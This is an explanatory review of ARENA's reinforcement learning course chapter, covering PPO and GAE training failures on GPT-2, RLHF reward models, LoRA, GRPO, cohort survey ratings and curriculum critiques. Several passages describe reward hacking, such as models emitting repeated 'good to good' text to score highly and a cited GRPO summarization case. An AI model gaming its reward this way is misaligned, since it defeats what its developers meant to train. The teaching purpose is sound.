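The most dramatic failures came from runs that used GAE to calculate the advantages. Around phase 60 of 200, two of them began to produce nonsense. One model, trained to be positive, wrote strings of "BAD", "Kyle" and "loved", one of which scored 0.89. The other repeated "good to good one good" and scored as high as 0.95. Meanwhile, the critic's error rose sharply and the models used a narrower range of tokens.

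The frozen GPT-2 gave the nonsensical "good to good" completions a log-probability of about −110, much higher than the −216 and −258 it gave the nonsense about Kyle. Language models tend to assign high probability to repeating a phrase that has already repeated several times, so a KL penalty may be a weak defence against loops. Once a loop has started, continuing it adds little to the penalty.

The learner blamed GAE for the collapse and switched to the one-step method. But these runs had another unusual feature: the code had copied the final reward to *every* token instead of giving it once at the end. The three-token example shows how much this matters. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95:

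| Reward given | First advantage | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| At every token | 2.70 | 1.47 | 0.60 |

GAE gives advantages of ordinary size when the reward comes once, but if it comes at every token, the returns grow with the length of the text. With a reward of 1 at each of 50 tokens, the return from the first token is 50, and a critic that starts near zero has a squared error there of about 2,500 instead of about 1. That could explain the exploding error even if GAE is working correctly.

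It doesn't prove that GAE was harmless, because the runs combined the two. A run with GAE and a single final reward would help settle it, and the learner listed one as future work.

### The missing human feedback

ARENA in 12 weeks describes the full RLHF procedure, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, as three steps. Developers first train the model on example answers written by people. They then ask people to rank several of the model's answers and train a *reward model* to predict those rankings. Finally, they train the language model with PPO against the reward model's scores. Set 2.4 covers the third step with a ready-made score in place of the reward model, so nobody gives feedback in the core exercises.

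Training a reward model on human preferences was bonus material in 2025. The core exercises that ARENA in 12 weeks assigns still use a fixed scoring function, and the sections after them cover LoRA and GRPO.

The missing step is fairly simple to describe. The reward model gives each of two answers a score, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the first:

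P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people made become more probable. This approach is attractive because nobody has to define a good answer. RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's textbook, explains that the method arose mainly for problems whose goals are hard to specify.

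Leaving this out makes the exercises much shorter, and learners still write all of the RL. But they miss the stage where human judgement and its particular errors enter. *Training from Rollouts* (Calvin University, 2026) notes that people may prefer a confident wrong answer to a messy correct one. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will then reward the wrong answer. The sentiment classifier gives learners some experience of a scorer that makes mistakes, but not of one that accurately predicts people's mistaken judgements.

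### LoRA and GRPO

The two later sections bring the exercises closer to how developers train models now. LoRA reduces the number of weights to train by freezing a large weight matrix and training two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while two thin matrices of rank 8 have 12,288 in total, about 2% as many. LoRA also removes the need to keep a second copy of the model in memory for the KL penalty, because switching off the added weights gives back the original model.

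GRPO removes the critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four answers to a maths problem are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

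Learners who have finished the film-review exercise have already written part of GRPO. All their completions start from the same prompt, so normalizing the rewards over the batch is the same calculation as GRPO's normalization over a group of answers. GRPO then gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas with a value head one token can have an advantage of 0.3 and the next −0.1. GRPO loses that detail, but it has no critic whose error can grow out of control.

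A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes GAE as less central to training language models now that methods such as GRPO don't use a value function. It adds that the same family of algorithms trains reasoning models, at larger scale and with verifiable rewards. ARENA taught its eighth cohort new material by Quarel on verifiable rewards. *What I Learned from RL and Agentic RL Interview Questions* lists learned reward models, which it describes as flexible but hackable, alongside verifiable rewards as the two approaches in current training.

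The problem that the full-stop exercise demonstrates also occurs with other algorithms. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes its author's first attempt at using GRPO on a language model, training one with 1.5 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters. The author had added a KL penalty to a standard script, but the training still led to reward hacking.

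## What participants and self-study learners report

ARENA surveys its London participants before the course begins and again on the last day. Both times, they rate their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). People who work through the materials alone have published much less, but some describe how they spent their time and which exercise sets they found worthwhile.

### Ratings before and after

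In the seventh cohort, the 29 participants' average rating for reinforcement learning rose from 4.0 to 7.0. Their ratings for narrower skills ended higher, at 9.1 for core definitions, 9.3 for building a DQN agent and 9.0 for building a PPO agent. The 26 people who completed the eighth cohort in June 2026 started and finished lower on all of these questions, but their ratings for the narrower skills rose more.

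| | Fifth cohort (spring 2025) | Sixth (autumn 2025) | Seventh (early 2026) | Eighth (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| RL overall | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Core definitions | 4.5 → 8.4 | 5.6 → 8.5 | 6.2 → 9.1 | 4.0 → 8.1 |
| Building DQN | 4.0 → 8.2 | 4.2 → 7.6 | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |
| Building PPO | – | – | 5.5 → 9.0 | 2.9 → 7.6 |
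| RLHF, given working PPO code | – | – | – | 4.6 → 8.5 |
| Estimated weeks to learn RL alone | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The fourth cohort, in September 2024, doesn't fit in the table because its 33 participants rated their confidence in four RL tasks only at the end, and out of 7 instead of 10. The average was 5.44, below the scores for interpretability (5.64) and for testing language models (6.0).

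In each of the four later cohorts, participants finished much more confident that they could build a DQN agent than that they knew reinforcement learning as a subject. That seems a fair judgement after one week, since the general question covered a whole field and the narrower ones covered an agent they had built about two weeks before the final survey.

ARENA says the eighth cohort's largest gains were in RL. This is true of the narrow questions, where the rating for building PPO rose by 4.7 points, but not of the general question, where the rating for RL rose by 3.0 points and the rating for testing language models rose by 3.6.

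The chapter has also become more popular since 2023, when it got less favourable reviews than interpretability. Across the four cohorts in the table, 28 of 110 people chose RL as their favourite part of the course. It came first in the sixth cohort, with nine votes to interpretability's eight, but in the seventh it got five to interpretability's 15.

### How far to trust the ratings

ARENA concluded that its fifth cohort had gone from novices to practitioners who could implement sophisticated RL algorithms, but it relied on participants' self-ratings and didn't test their skills. Self-ratings can't establish that conclusion, and they are weaker evidence in RL than in most programming because RL code can fail silently. Someone can give themselves a 9 for building PPO without ever having found a bug in it unaided. A better test would be to give participants a PPO implementation with a known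 mistake, such as treating CartPole's time limit as a fall, and count how many find it.

The survey also has no comparison group. People keen enough to get into ARENA would probably have learned some RL in those five weeks anyway, and the survey can't show how much.

Some participants in the sixth cohort told ARENA that the survey might understate their progress, because they gave their starting ratings before finding out how much they didn't know. Suppose someone rates themselves 4 at the start and 7 at the end, then decides that the 4 should have been a 2. The survey records a gain of 3, but the person now thinks it was 5.

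ARENA therefore asked the seventh cohort how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves or got it right. In the eighth cohort, most people thought they had been about right, a significant minority said they had rated themselves too low, and two said too high. For people who first rated themselves too low, the measured gain is larger than the real one. ARENA asked about their knowledge in general, so it can't use the answers to correct the RL figures.

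Differences between cohorts are even harder to interpret. Some of the seventh cohort already knew a fair amount of RL, which ARENA thinks contributed to their high scores. That cohort started at 6.1 out of 10 for DQN and could gain at most 3.9 points, so its gain of 3.2 doesn't mean it was taught worse than the eighth cohort, which gained 4.6. ARENA attributes the eighth cohort's low starting scores to its many doctoral researchers from other fields, who it thinks were especially aware of what they had yet to learn. If that is right, some of the gap between the two cohorts exists because the eighth rated its own skill more modestly.

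### How long the chapter takes alone

Participants hadn't tried to learn the RL week's content alone, but the seventh cohort guessed that reaching the same standard that way would have taken them 3.0 weeks on average. The eighth cohort guessed 3.3 weeks, the highest figure for any week of their course.

One learner who did it kept a record. *ARENA learning experience*, a log of self-study from 2023, puts the whole RL chapter at 16 hours:

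| Exercise set | Hours |
|---|---|
| Intro to RL | 2.5 |
| DQN | 7.0 |
| PPO | 4.0 |
| RLHF | 2.5 |

The logged time is a little over half of a five-day ARENA week, at roughly six hours of work a day. DQN took seven hours, nearly half the total. The learner already knew some RL and described the first set of exercises as a memory refresher. The log covers an older version of the exercises and doesn't show how well the learner could use the methods afterwards, though the learner did post a result from PPO on the Atari game Breakout. Even so, the logged time is hard to reconcile with an estimate of three weeks.

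The estimates also assume that people studying alone would finish. One participant in the eighth cohort said the course hadn't taught the material much faster than private study would have, and that its main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of it alone. Published accounts of self-study can't show how often people give up, because those who do are less likely to write one.

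Zhang, a software engineer who had studied some machine learning in a master's degree before GPT-2 came out, started learning interpretability with an AI tutor earlier in 2026 and then completed the ARENA programme on his own. He rated the experience 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment. His only complaints were that the order of the sections was sometimes confusing and that studying alone could be isolating. His score is for the whole programme, so it is weak evidence about the RL chapter. General praise for ARENA may not cover RL at all. One participant in an early six-week course called the materials very high quality but had missed the RL chapter because of other commitments.

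### Which exercise sets are worth doing

The most detailed criticism of the chapter comes from a 2025 guide for self-study learners, which Zhang consulted often. Its author had just finished the London course and already knew much of the theory, but hadn't tried to learn the material on their own.

The author hesitantly recommended doing the full DQN set. Developers mostly no longer use DQN, but its Q-value update resembles the way PPO trains its critic. In both, a network learns to predict future reward from a target that partly depends on its own predictions. Someone who has seen this go wrong in DQN should find the critic easier to understand. That is a better reason for teaching DQN than ARENA gives in its public documents, though learning this may not take seven hours.

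The PPO set got the worst review. The reviewer recommended its opening overview and found the rest interesting, but wasn't sure all of it was correct and thought it explained GAE badly. Since PPO comes up again in the RLHF set, the reviewer suggested that people might skip most of the PPO set and still get much of the value.

That would save a day, but learners would miss the chance to test their code on the PPO set's probe environments and CartPole before adding a language model. The complaint about GAE also matters, because a clear explanation might have helped the learner whose GPT-2 runs collapsed to suspect the repeated rewards as well as GAE.

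ARENA may not have fixed these problems. Its list of 2026 curriculum changes includes new RL material on verifiable rewards but no revision of the PPO exercises. It has also moved the exercises to a new website and stopped updating the old pages. Those pages remain online so that existing links still work, so people studying alone can easily end up with an out-of-date version.

The author had no such doubts about the RLHF set and recommended all of it.

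The guide generally advises trying the important exercises before looking at the solutions and, when stuck, taking only the missing piece of information. The later parts of a day tend to matter less than the earlier ones, and people in London mostly don't have time for the bonus sections. Someone studying alone doesn't need to keep pace with a partner and can skip whatever doesn't interest them.

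### Rushed lectures and uneven pairs

In-person participants can ask a teaching assistant when they don't understand an explanation, and many of them praise the RL teaching. One participant in the seventh cohort said that Quarel made the concepts intuitive without losing depth. Several in the eighth singled out the RL lectures for their clarity.

In the eighth cohort, around ten of the 26 participants criticised the morning lectures, most often because they felt rushed, particularly in RL. A few thought the slides had too much technical material. Participants suggested longer lectures with less time for pair programming, or reading the material first and using a later session for questions. ARENA is considering bookable one-to-one sessions and afternoon drop-ins for the hardest days of the interpretability and RL weeks.

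More help on the day may not be enough, because the RL chapter now has to fit new material into fewer days than it had in 2023. Six people in the eighth cohort thought the whole course was too short, mainly because they wanted more time to review what they had learned and to catch up if they fell behind.

Pair programming divided opinion in the eighth cohort more than anything else in the course. Many called it the most valuable way to learn the material, but it can be uncomfortable for someone with less experience. Deco, a software engineer who had worked in Apple's Swift language, attended both ARENA and ARBOx, a two-week version of the course in Oxford. At ARBOx he was often the weaker partner, trying to remember basic PyTorch commands while paired with people who had postgraduate or professional experience in machine learning.

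Working in pairs also affects the survey. Two people who finish the PPO exercises together have one working agent, and the weaker partner may not have written the hard parts. Both can reasonably feel more confident afterwards, but perhaps only one could build the agent again alone.

### Too little about alignment

The 2025 guide also criticised the course as a whole because, despite having "alignment" in its name, ARENA had almost nothing on how to align AI systems apart from the part of RLHF that trains the model against a score. It didn't cover scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge directly, or AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers.

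A reader replied that people were expected to learn about alignment from other courses and come to ARENA for technical skills. That is reasonable and fits ARENA's aim of training research engineers. But if the guide was right, the RLHF set was the only part of the 2025 course in which participants practised an alignment method, and its core exercises had them optimize for full stops and the sentiment of film reviews. The objection is an argument for giving that set more time.

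ARENA expanded the course in 2026. McDougall wrote a new chapter on alignment science with five exercise sets, each meant to take one or two days:

- emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely
- the science of misalignment
- interpreting reasoning models
- the psychology of language models and "thought anchors", the steps in a model's reasoning that most influence where it ends up
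- investigator agents, AI systems that examine other models

ARENA also added material on AI control to the week on testing language models. The eighth cohort liked both additions, though some of the alignment science sets took more than a day.

This answers much of the criticism, but the new chapter seems to be mostly about finding and understanding bad behaviour, and less about training a model to avoid it. Scalable oversight was still among the topics the eighth cohort most often asked ARENA to add. The course also stayed at five weeks, with no separate week for alignment science, so most participants can only have done part of the chapter.

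### Research sprints instead of exercises

A more radical criticism is that people at this stage should be doing research. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former participant and teaching assistant, would replace the exercises with four week-long projects. Applicants would already have to know the content of the current notebooks, which an automated quiz could test. One of the four weeks would cover fine-tuning or using RL to make "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it.

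The author mainly argues that ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with tests that check learners' answers, while researchers have to choose the experiment, set up the computing and decide what a result means. The author adds that ARENA participants mostly use the training settings provided, because they have no time to tune them or learn to recognise when the settings are at fault.

This point is especially strong for the RL chapter. Much of the difficulty in RL is telling whether a bad result comes from the code, the settings or too little training, and the exercises remove one of those possibilities by providing the settings. The learner who compared different sizes of GPT-2 ran into this problem only by going beyond the exercises.

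ARENA gives participants a final week for their own projects, and the eighth cohort also had a hackathon. Participants valued having two chances to do research, and several wanted more time for projects. But only three of the 26 chose the project and careers week as their favourite, compared with eight who chose RL, so there is no sign that most wanted to drop the exercises.

The proposal also argues that ARENA's main benefit is as a signal to other programmes that someone is capable. Many participants have done safety research before they arrive, and at least four people who took ARBOx, a much shorter course, went on to competitive research fellowships. The proposal adds that all four probably had a good chance of getting in anyway.

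Hindmarch, ARENA's programme lead, replied that the ARBOx results could just as well mean that a structured course makes people better applicants. In unpublished work, ARENA compared people close to its admission cutoff and found that attending affected what they did next. He acknowledged that this effect could come from the signal or from the teaching. An ARBOx organiser added that participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether the course had helped them develop technical skills, and much lower scores for its value as a signal. These ratings are weak evidence, because participants were rating themselves and only the people who select applicants can judge the signal.

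The two sides were closer on whether research projects would teach more than exercises. Hindmarch expected projects to teach more if everyone arrived knowing the ARENA material, but he doubted that enough people would, because many struggle to get through it by themselves. He also thought there were already plenty of research programmes and fewer that teach the skills. Another commenter calculated that someone who did one notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to prepare. The author replied that people don't need to finish every notebook. As a participant, the author had seen only two of the five large interpretability notebooks and still managed to teach that week.

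The entry requirement would be a particular problem for the RL week, which the eighth cohort thought would take the longest to learn alone. An applicant could pass a quiz on what the clip in PPO does without being able to find out why their agent isn't learning.
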